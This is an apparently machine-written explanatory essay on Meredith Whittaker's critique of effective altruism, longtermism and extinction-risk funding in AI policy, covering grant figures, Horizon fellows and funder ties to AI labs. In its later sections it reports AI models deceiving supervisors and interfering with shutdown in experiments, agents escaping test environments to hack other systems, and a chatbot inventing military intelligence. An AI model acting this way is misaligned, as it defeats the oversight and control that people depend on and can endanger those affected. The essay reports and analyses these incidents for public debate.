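# Meredith Whittaker's criticism of effective altruism and longtermist influence on AI policy

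## Whittaker's argument and the movements it is aimed at

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has argued in interviews and talks that warnings of AI ending humanity have no evidence behind them, draw attention away from people whom AI systems harm today, and suit the companies that build the technology. Her criticism is relevant to two connected movements, effective altruism and longtermism, because their donors pay for much of the research and advocacy on extinction risks. But her interviews attack the idea of extinction risk from AI much more directly than they attack the movements, so how far her criticism applies to the movements depends largely on how they are linked to that idea.

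### From Google to Signal

Whittaker studied literature and joined Google in 2006 as a temporary worker with no computer science degree, according to a BBC profile that Oslobođenje published in Serbian as *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026). She stayed for more than a decade. Her AI Now Institute biography, *Meredith Whittaker*, credits her with founding Google's Open Research Group and co-founding M-Lab, a worldwide network that measures internet performance.

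Whittaker's doubts about machine learning go back to about 2013, when she controlled a budget and, according to TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*, someone asked her to fund a system that would predict genocides. She wanted to know how the builders would define a genocide and what data they would use to teach the system to recognise one. She worried that people would trust a supposedly intelligent system built on sloppy data. That concern applies even if the system is not intelligent, and it recurs in nearly everything she has said since.

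Late in 2017 a colleague told Whittaker about Project Maven, a secret contract under which Google was developing AI for the US Defense Department's drones. She and thousands of other employees protested, Google gave up the contract, and the data-analysis company Palantir took it over. In 2018 she helped organise a walkout of some 20,000 staff. She left Google in 2019. In *Meredith Whittaker revolutionizing tech privacy and power*, she told Kawasaki that Google had retaliated by changing her duties until she could no longer accept the job. Google maintains that she chose to leave, according to an editor's note in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

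By then she had co-founded AI Now. She later advised the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices, and in 2022 became president of Signal. The app costs about $50 million a year to run and sells no advertising, because it holds almost no data about its users. Whittaker often asks who profits from a story about AI, and it is fair to ask the same about hers, since describing AI as surveillance is good publicity for a private messenger. But she held that view well before she took the job.

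### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded the charitable-giving group Giving What We Can in 2009 and named the wider movement in 2011. The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic, explains in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that its first concerns were poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. But by 2006 Ord was already working with Nick Bostrom, who had founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, partly to study the dangers of machines with general intelligence. Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, traces the movement's talent for fundraising to these early ties.

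Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, above all by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruists are divided on it. The idea quickly attracted funding. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* cited the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and a Longtermism Fund at Longview Philanthropy.

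An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses one has three premises: people may build a machine that can outsmart every other intelligence, they may be unable to control it, and it may do things they do not want. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious. The philosopher Karina Vold set out these premises in 2017, and Will Heaven summarised them in an MIT Technology Review article, which Low (2023) reposted in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

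The step from "do the most good" to AI relies on expected value, which is the good an action would do multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. The best action is the one with the highest expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor has $1 million to give. A malaria charity that saves one life for every $5,000 would almost certainly save 200 lives with the gift. A research grant of the same size would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the grant saves 80 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by 100 million), fewer than the malaria charity. If a trillion people who might live later also count, the grant saves about 10,000 lives in expectation, 50 times as many as the malaria charity.

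The result depends on the probability and the number of future people, neither of which anyone can observe. If the probability is one in 100 billion instead of one in 100 million, the grant is worth ten lives, even with a trillion future people. If the number of future people is large enough, almost any probability justifies the grant. Émile Torres, a critic Sirius interviews in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, attributes to Bostrom a calculation that starts from a 1 percent chance of 10<sup>52</sup> future digital lives, a figure so large that no charity for living people can compete with it.

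In the same example, a donor who thought the grant cut the risk by more than one in 40 million would choose it for the sake of people already alive, even without longtermism. Many people in the movement think the danger is large. Ord, in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. So arguing against concern for the far future does not refute the worry about AI, though disputing the probability might.

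### What Whittaker has said since 2023

Whittaker mostly disputes the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began warning that machines might surpass and destroy people. He also told CNN that his concerns were more "existentially serious" than those of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. In the Fast Company interview, Whittaker interpreted this as a rich man with investments in AI companies saying "Those aren't existential to me". She complained that Hinton had shown no solidarity when Google punished employees for speaking up. On extinction, she said she saw no evidence that large models "have the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers.

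The point about consciousness doesn't address Vold's argument, which requires only that a system be capable and hard to control. The point about unplugging does address the second premise, but it is hard to reconcile with Whittaker's view that a few corporations increasingly supply the infrastructure of social and economic institutions. She describes this in a Slate interview from the same period, excerpted at length in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. The more institutions depend on that infrastructure, the harder it becomes for anyone to switch the machines off.

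Whittaker also makes her best-known moral argument in the Slate interview. She says that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe already face threats from AI systems. She argues that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the harm to everyone else does not matter until then. She calls this her core objection to "the focus on the long-term, instead of the focus on the short-term".

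An effective altruist would say that this gets the reasoning wrong. An expected-value calculation counts a billionaire and a warehouse worker equally, and extinction ranks high because it would kill everyone. That seems to be what longtermists believe, but Whittaker is talking about what their argument implies, and she says that those who make it may not state the implication openly. If lawmakers act on the threat that frightens powerful people and postpone the others, counting everyone equally in the calculation does little for the people whom those other threats affect.

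In June 2023, two weeks after Hinton, the heads of leading AI companies and many others signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, Whittaker told MIT Technology Review that "there's no more evidence now than there was in 1950". She said that fear is exciting, that "ghost stories are contagious", and that what people were describing was "much closer to an article of faith" than to science. Heaven's article shows that the other side grants some of this. Vold, who had signed the statement, wrote in the 2017 paper that arguments about unprecedented events can only be theoretical, and that speculation about how or when they might happen cannot be checked by observation. She and Whittaker agree that nobody has observed anything like this, but they differ on whether a theoretical argument is reason enough to act.

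The comparison with 1950 has held up less well than the rest of Whittaker's argument. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which models deceived the people supervising them or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Those results concern control, and any conclusion about extinction is still an inference from them, but no comparable results existed in 1950.

Whittaker came closest to a claim about money in October 2023, at the Washington Post's *The Futurist Summit*. Asked whether Congress would regulate AI competently, she spoke of billions of dollars in lobbying by big technology companies and of "a full-on media operations campaign" to displace concern about social harms with "religious sci-fi fantasies" about superintelligence. She did not mention any foundation or philanthropist. In the same conversation she dismissed generative AI as not very useful. Later systems have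 made that judgement out of date, but the rest of her case does not depend on it.

Whittaker argues most fully that warnings of AI doom serve business interests in Al Jazeera's *AI and Surveillance Capitalism* (February 2024), a filmed conversation with the researcher Camille François. She calls existential risk "an extraordinarily good advertisement for these technologies", since every army, government and multinational would want a machine that powerful. She thinks this talk also distracts from discrimination by AI systems, the way they obscure who is accountable for harmful decisions, and the surveillance that supplies their data. She accepts that some of those who spread the idea are "true believers". Her argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, because sincere warnings can promote the technology as effectively as cynical ones.

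In 2025 and 2026 she also warned repeatedly about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf across many applications. *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) reports her concern that such agents endanger secure messaging. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she described Microsoft's Copilot agents as a backdoor into private data. An agent that can read a person's screen or files can also read the messages there, however well Signal encrypts them in transit.

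In October 2026 she again discussed extinction risk, in an interview with the BBC. Mohan (2026), in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, reports her view that fears of AI turning on humanity lack a scientific basis, and that careless use is the real and more immediate danger. Her example is an incident reported by CNN, in which a chatbot used by US intelligence allegedly invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and the United States began to prepare a military response. She argues that no one should call a system superintelligent if it nearly starts a war by getting its facts wrong. She also directly links Project Maven to a US missile strike on a school in Iran earlier in 2026, which she says relied on that system and on outdated intelligence. Palantir told the BBC that there is no evidence its software was to blame, and the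 US military had not published its findings when Oslobođenje carried the interview.

These examples bring Whittaker closer to her opponents than her tone suggests. People who study existential risk also worry about a faulty machine setting off a war between two nuclear powers. Heaven notes that many of their scenarios involve thoughtless or malicious deployment, and that dumb machines with too much leeway could also be disastrous. Whittaker rejects one mechanism, in which a machine escapes human control and acts on its own, but she does not deny that AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

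### How far the criticism names the movement

Whittaker mentions neither effective altruism nor longtermism in her interviews with Fast Company, MIT Technology Review or Al Jazeera, which together contain most of what she has said about extinction. She explicitly criticizes Hinton, the technology companies and the existential risk narrative. She comes closest to longtermist vocabulary in Slate, where she refers to "the focus on the long-term", a priority that longtermists openly defend.

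Allied critics name effective altruism directly. Crary argues against effective altruism and longtermism as both philosophies and institutions, but it would be a mistake to read her argument into Whittaker's interviews. Not all the allies share Whittaker's dismissal of distant risks. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives but says it takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously.

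To turn Whittaker's criticism on the movement, one has to add a premise of fact: that EA-linked donors and organisations did much to carry existential risk into public debate and into government. It is a reasonable premise to test. The largest such funder of AI safety work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and it publishes its grants. With that addition, the argument runs like this:

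1. Nobody has produced evidence that AI will end humanity.
2. Ample evidence exists that AI systems harm people now, and people with little power most of all.
3. Lawmakers, journalists and donors have only so much attention and money.
4. Talk of extinction, which EA-linked donors help to pay for, uses up part of both and makes the companies' products look more powerful than they are.
5. Policy that starts from extinction therefore leaves present harms in place and strengthens the companies responsible for them.

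Whittaker states the first two premises outright. She only implies the third when she talks about distraction, but it is explicit in Heaven's article. The fourth combines three checkable claims.

One criticism concerns money and policy influence. Whittaker attributes the spending to technology companies, but when the criticism is aimed at the movement, it is that philanthropic money has placed people and ideas in government. Grant and staffing records can show how much money there was and where it went, though they are weaker evidence of what it changed.

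To call one concern a "distraction" from another is to claim that it takes money or attention the other would otherwise have had. If talk of extinction drew attention away from biased or abusive systems in 2023, people must have talked less about those systems than they would have done otherwise. The amount of talk about extinction does not show this by itself, because interest in both can rise together.

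The last claim is that the movement and the labs, meaning the companies that build the most capable models, have a common interest. The weak form of this claim is that fear advertises the product by making it look impressive. The strong form is that the result is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain, for example because only the largest companies can afford to comply. If the labs lobbied hard against laws that EA-linked groups wanted, that would count against the strong form, but the weak form could still be true.

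### Data, computing power and "The Steep Cost of Capture"

Whittaker's argument rests on a view of what AI is. She dates the current era to 2012, when researchers showed that techniques from the late 1980s could do new things with enormous amounts of data and computing power. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, already owned both because they had spent years collecting personal data to sell advertising. In the Al Jazeera conversation, she describes AI as almost "a surveillance derivative" because it grows out of the surveillance business, needs its data and produces more. She told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *AI = surveillance*, that a facial recognition camera meant to read emotions creates a record about a passer-by whether or not the reading is correct.

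Whittaker had made the case at length in 2021, before ChatGPT, in her essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". She argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade owed less to scientific breakthroughs than to concentrated data and computing resources. University researchers who want to work at the frontier must therefore rely on tech companies for computing power, data and often funding, which gives the companies power over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it. She compared this to the US military's influence over American science during the Cold War. In the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, she says OpenAI fits the pattern because it had to ally itself with Microsoft to get the cloud computing it needed to build its models.

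If AI is something that a few firms make out of data and hardware, then asking whether it is dangerous means asking what those firms will build and whom they will let use it. Treating the machine itself as the threat either leaves out its owners or makes them the people who must keep it under control. And if funders influence which questions researchers ask, then a large body of research on extinction is a reason to examine who funded it. The essay is about corporate money in universities, but its reasoning can fairly be extended to charitable foundations, because a funder's influence on research does not depend on the funder's motives.

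Whittaker's account explains who controls AI and who gains from it, but does not address whether a sufficiently capable system could escape control. AI could be dangerous in that way even if its ownership is concentrated. Someone who takes Vold's premises seriously might be more afraid after reading Whittaker's description of the industry, in which a few companies are under pressure to report growth every quarter.

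### What Whittaker wants instead

Her remedies target the business model, regardless of what a given AI model can do. On Miah Hammond-Errey's podcast Technology and Security in 2024, she began with structural separation, splitting the companies so that those who own the computing infrastructure do not also control the platforms and services that run on it. She would also ban surveillance advertising, which would cut off much of the personal data that AI companies use. She thinks even a moderate reading of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, could support such a ban. Finally, she wants public digital infrastructure under more democratic control.

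She favours personal liability for company directors and executives, and far more disclosure than voluntary commitments produce. She wants outsiders to compare marketing claims with what the systems do, but warns of "audit washing", where an accountancy firm works through a checklist and declares that it found no problems. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction also ask for audits and liability, so the two camps agree more on remedies than on what the problem is.

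Whittaker has little faith in legislators. At the Washington Post event she said that the Writers Guild of America had done the best job so far of regulating AI, by striking in 2023 until the Hollywood studios accepted limits on its use. She then looked to the actors' union and to drivers' unions that contest automated management at Uber and Lyft. She also distrusts laws that restrain technology companies by handing their surveillance powers to the state, as she says Britain's Online Safety Act does. "Being right is not a strategy," she says in the AI Now conversation, a view that fits her experience at Google, where the Maven protesters could withhold their labour as well as make arguments.

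## What grant and staffing records show about money and influence

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its programme on AI risk began in 2016. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, puts the programme's grants at $330 million by 2023. For later years, Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

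These figures add up to about $850 million by the end of 2025, and the true total is probably higher. The sums for 2024 onwards cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), with no mention of policy grants. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a figure of $400 million for 2025, based on Coefficient's published grants. Its compiler did not know how much Coefficient had given in unpublished grants.

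Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That puts AI safety's share between a third and two-fifths, depending on which count one uses. Most of the rest went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

The other EA-linked donors are much smaller. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and $30 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. Its 2026 estimates are $350 million, $30 million and $100 million, respectively. Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which would have ranked near the top of such a list, opened in February 2022 and said it had committed about $160 million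 across all its causes by September. Two months later FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received their money.

The word "speculative" fits some of this work better than the rest. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of that research is about systems nobody has built yet. But Redwood Research, which is to get more than $70 million over two years, also helped investigate a real incident in which OpenAI's agents spent days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

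The critics are largely right about where the money goes. Coefficient Giving's account of its AI spending does not mention the harms Whittaker talks about, such as biased decisions and surveillance at work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the nearest thing, a separate call for proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call offers $10 million to $30 million in total, less than a fifth of the grant to Resolution.

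### Spending in 2025, compared three ways

Critics usually compare the roughly $500 million a year with the money available to address AI's present harms. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Network and eight other foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme meant to give people more say over how AI affects work, education, culture and democracy. The programme runs for five years, so it would provide $100 million a year if the foundations spend the money evenly.

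Defenders of effective altruism more often point to the influence of AI companies. Meta disclosed about $26 million in federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. These figures exclude election spending, which grew quickly that year. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes multi-million-dollar advertising campaigns and $100 million super PACs, American committees that can spend without limit on elections. Backers of the most prominent super PAC, Leading the Future, include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

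| Money in 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest EA-linked funders of AI safety | about $525 million | Mostly research, security and training |
| Humanity AI | $100 million | One year's share of a five-year pledge |
| Industry super PACs | $100 million or more | Elections |
| Federal lobbying by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | about $32 million | All subjects, not only AI |
| Meta's research and development | more than $50 billion | All products |

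EA-linked donors gave $525 million in grants, about five times what Humanity AI spent and about sixteen times what the three companies spent on lobbying, but only around 1 percent of what Meta alone spent on research and development. Whether the total is large or small therefore depends on the comparison.

The first comparison is the relevant one for the claim that distant risks take philanthropic money from present harms. It probably overstates the gap, because Humanity AI is a single pledge and the foundations behind it also make their own grants. The second comparison is less damaging than it sounds, since most of the $525 million paid for researchers, who don't lobby. The third is useful for judging who steers the technology, and the donors' money is very small by that comparison. The gap is wider still in 2026. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant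 losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's stock market filing.

None of these comparisons separates out the money spent on policy, which is a much smaller sum and the one critics have most reason to examine.

### The Horizon fellows and RAND

Much of the case about policy influence comes from Bordelon's (2023) Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical expertise in government. Horizon was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

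In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of fellows. Horizon's founders ran the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own legal entity. They chose and trained the fellows and helped each find a host for one or two years. The host supervised the fellow's work, and Horizon paid the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay staff in Congress and federal agencies in this way. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

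The three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues". At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. How much they did there and afterwards is harder to establish. Senator Martin Heinrich's office told Bordelon that its fellow always worked under senior staff and that the senator made the decisions. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a semiconductor and science law. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was helping with his plan to license advanced AI.

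Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. He called Open Philanthropy's funding of Horizon fellows a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said his organisation had no active part in screening, training or placing them. Both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows in Congress.

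The denial about screening needs a qualification, because Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The same document said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later page on the fellowship no longer included that language. The most natural reading of the evidence seems to be that the fellowship recruited from a pool of like-minded people without testing anyone's beliefs.

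Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the US government, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both grants. Also in April, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND said that Alstott wanted it kept private because it was unfinished, and that strict rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

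The comparison with lobbying favours the critics. Horizon and RAND together received $27.3 million in 2023, some of it for biosecurity. That year OpenAI disclosed $260,000 of federal lobbying, and Meta about $19 million. For a short period, when few people in Congress knew much about AI, EA-linked money bought a good deal more expert presence in Washington than the labs' lobbying budgets did. The largest investment went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy gave $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The centre says it has complete independence over its research, and some of its staff work on present harms.

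Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised Horizon fellowships for 2027 and described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Everyone who has completed the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic evaluation that recommends giving Horizon more money. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time by the time of the Politico investigation. A programme like this may have more influence through such careers than through anything fellows draft in their first year.

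Placement lists and grant databases show that these people had access, but not what a senator would have done without them. Congress was short of expertise anyway. In October, Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, still could not find a House member who employed someone to work only on AI. An office without a Horizon fellow might have relied on another fellowship or on company lobbyists, or ignored the subject. Separating these possibilities would require comparing similar offices with and without fellows over several years.

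Later events suggest that the access did not give lasting control. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI and wanted regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wanted evidence of a specific threat before legislating. *Politico*'s *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) attributed the wider change of mood to a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with money from Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, among others. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name for promoting AI "doom".

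### Funders with stakes in the labs

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president.

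People who worry about AI risk still argue over the OpenAI grant. Some say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they fear. According to Campos and Schiff, others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly earlier than planned, while the grant may have bought some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. If OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, it is hard to claim that the grant did much good unless that influence was real. OpenAI's later history gives little sign that the influence lasted, and Moskovitz eventually fell out with the company's leaders as it became more commercial.

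The links with Anthropic are closer. When Dario Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021, he approached Tallinn, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Moskovitz joined the same $124 million funding round. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy programme officer Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-person board, though he held no financial interest in the company. RAND's Matheny had by then joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, joined the company in early 2025.

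Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic raises record $81.3 billion in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On the same day, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) estimated Jaan Tallinn's assets at €15.5 billion. His Survival and Flourishing Fund supports efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Tallinn, one of the main donors to such efforts, therefore owes much of his fortune to a company they would restrict.

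Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article in which Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic should slow down. It would be odd for someone driven by the share price to say that on the day of the flotation. But the transfer removes only the couple's personal financial interest, since a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

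Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is about 14 times what Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), the journalist Alex Shultz objects to so much wealth going to people who are effective altruists or close to it. If donors with Anthropic shares pay for most outside research on AI safety, the people who check the lab's work will depend on its success for their budgets, which is a problem whatever one thinks of effective altruism.

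### Ordinary philanthropy, and who pays the critics

The funders argue that they do what foundations have always done, which is to pick a neglected subject, pay people to study it and publish most of the grants. Zwetsloot said that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees do not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

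This is a reasonable defence of the early grants, but a weaker one for a field that expects well over $1 billion in 2026. Publishing a grant is also only partial disclosure, because someone who meets a Senate aide has no reason to look up who funds the aide's salary. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon could easily provide that, and it would answer much of the objection.

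Whittaker's own institutions depend on wealthy donors too. The MacArthur and Ford foundations have both funded AI Now. Two of her AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised the Federal Trade Commission in the same period as she did, so her side of the argument has also had access to government. Signal's foundation began in 2018 with $50 million from Brian Acton, who made his fortune by selling WhatsApp to Facebook, and Open Philanthropy also started with money made from Facebook.

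## What experiments and media counts show about speculative risks and attention

The complaint that work on extinction risk is a speculative distraction combines the claim that the dangers are speculative with the claim that talking about them takes attention from people whom AI harms today. Either claim could be true without the other. News of an approaching asteroid would displace other stories even if the astronomy was sound, while a baseless scare might not displace any.

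### What has changed since 1950

Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think in 1950, when only a handful of computers could store their own programs. The next year he said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design successively better machines. Neither man could observe anything like a modern AI system, so Whittaker's date is a fair label for a danger known only by argument.

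Her remark that the evidence had not improved by 2023 was already an overstatement. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, had studied how models go wrong on inputs unlike their training data. In Heaven's article, which Low reposted, Hendrycks worries about a system that is dangerous because it is broken rather than all-powerful. Still, the models in such studies could do little damage.

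The 2025 experiments on deception and shutdown were followed by failures outside the laboratory. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

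These results bear on different premises of Vold's argument. The escapes are evidence of unwanted behaviour and of controls that failed for a time, while the institute's test is evidence only of capability, because the testers had asked the models to break in.

None of this establishes that AI will cause human extinction. To do so, a system would have to keep control of computers after people noticed, defeat a determined effort to stop it, and have some physical means of killing people everywhere. No experiment has shown a model doing all that. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined two of the best-known predictions of 2025, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He traced both to the same three steps: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment, meaning that the machine's aims conflict fatally with ours.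 If each step had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. At 10 percent each, it would be 0.1 percent. El Louadi wrote before the results of 2026, which probably should raise some of these probabilities, but no experiment measures them directly.

Experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are informed judgements about something that has never happened, so there is no track record to check them against. A frequently cited survey of machine learning researchers found a median estimate of 5 percent for an outcome such as human extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). "Speculative" is still a fair word for these probabilities, but it no longer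 fits the claim that capable systems sometimes escape the controls people put on them.

### Careless deployment as an explanation

Whittaker would probably reply that these failures show careless deployment. She told the BBC in October 2026 that the risk is very real but has nothing to do with horror stories told by excited boys, according to Oslobođenje. Her worry about military AI goes back to Project Maven and the phrase "compress the kill chain", meaning to shorten the time between a machine finding a target and someone deciding to fire. Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, told the BBC that a human always makes the final decision. But a person with less time to think is a weaker safeguard, so this only partly answers her objection.

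Her explanation fits the escapes quite well. Companies chose to run agents that could hack in environments that failed to contain them, so it makes sense to ask who approved that before asking about the machine. Her explanation fits her own leading example less well. The chatbot that allegedly invented a Chinese nuclear shipment failed because it got its facts wrong, whereas the agents that broke out succeeded at something difficult. Better management could prevent both kinds of failure only if managers can foresee what a system will do, which gets harder as models get better at finding flaws that people have missed.

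Several other critics accept that AI could cause a disaster but doubt that a rogue superintelligence is the most likely cause. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* gives the example of AI built into nuclear weapons, where a flawed and rather stupid system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a superintelligent one. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argues that the harms people fear from a rogue AI are far more likely to come from a "rogue human" with AI's help, and to come much sooner. Franzen likewise worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. If these critics are right, the money should go first to controls on users and armies, though some of it would still go to preventing mass death.

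### The survey experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

People who study AI's present harms and people who study its future dangers have a history of hostility. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling an audience in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other". For years the two sides argued, with hardly any data, about whether one concern crowds out the other.

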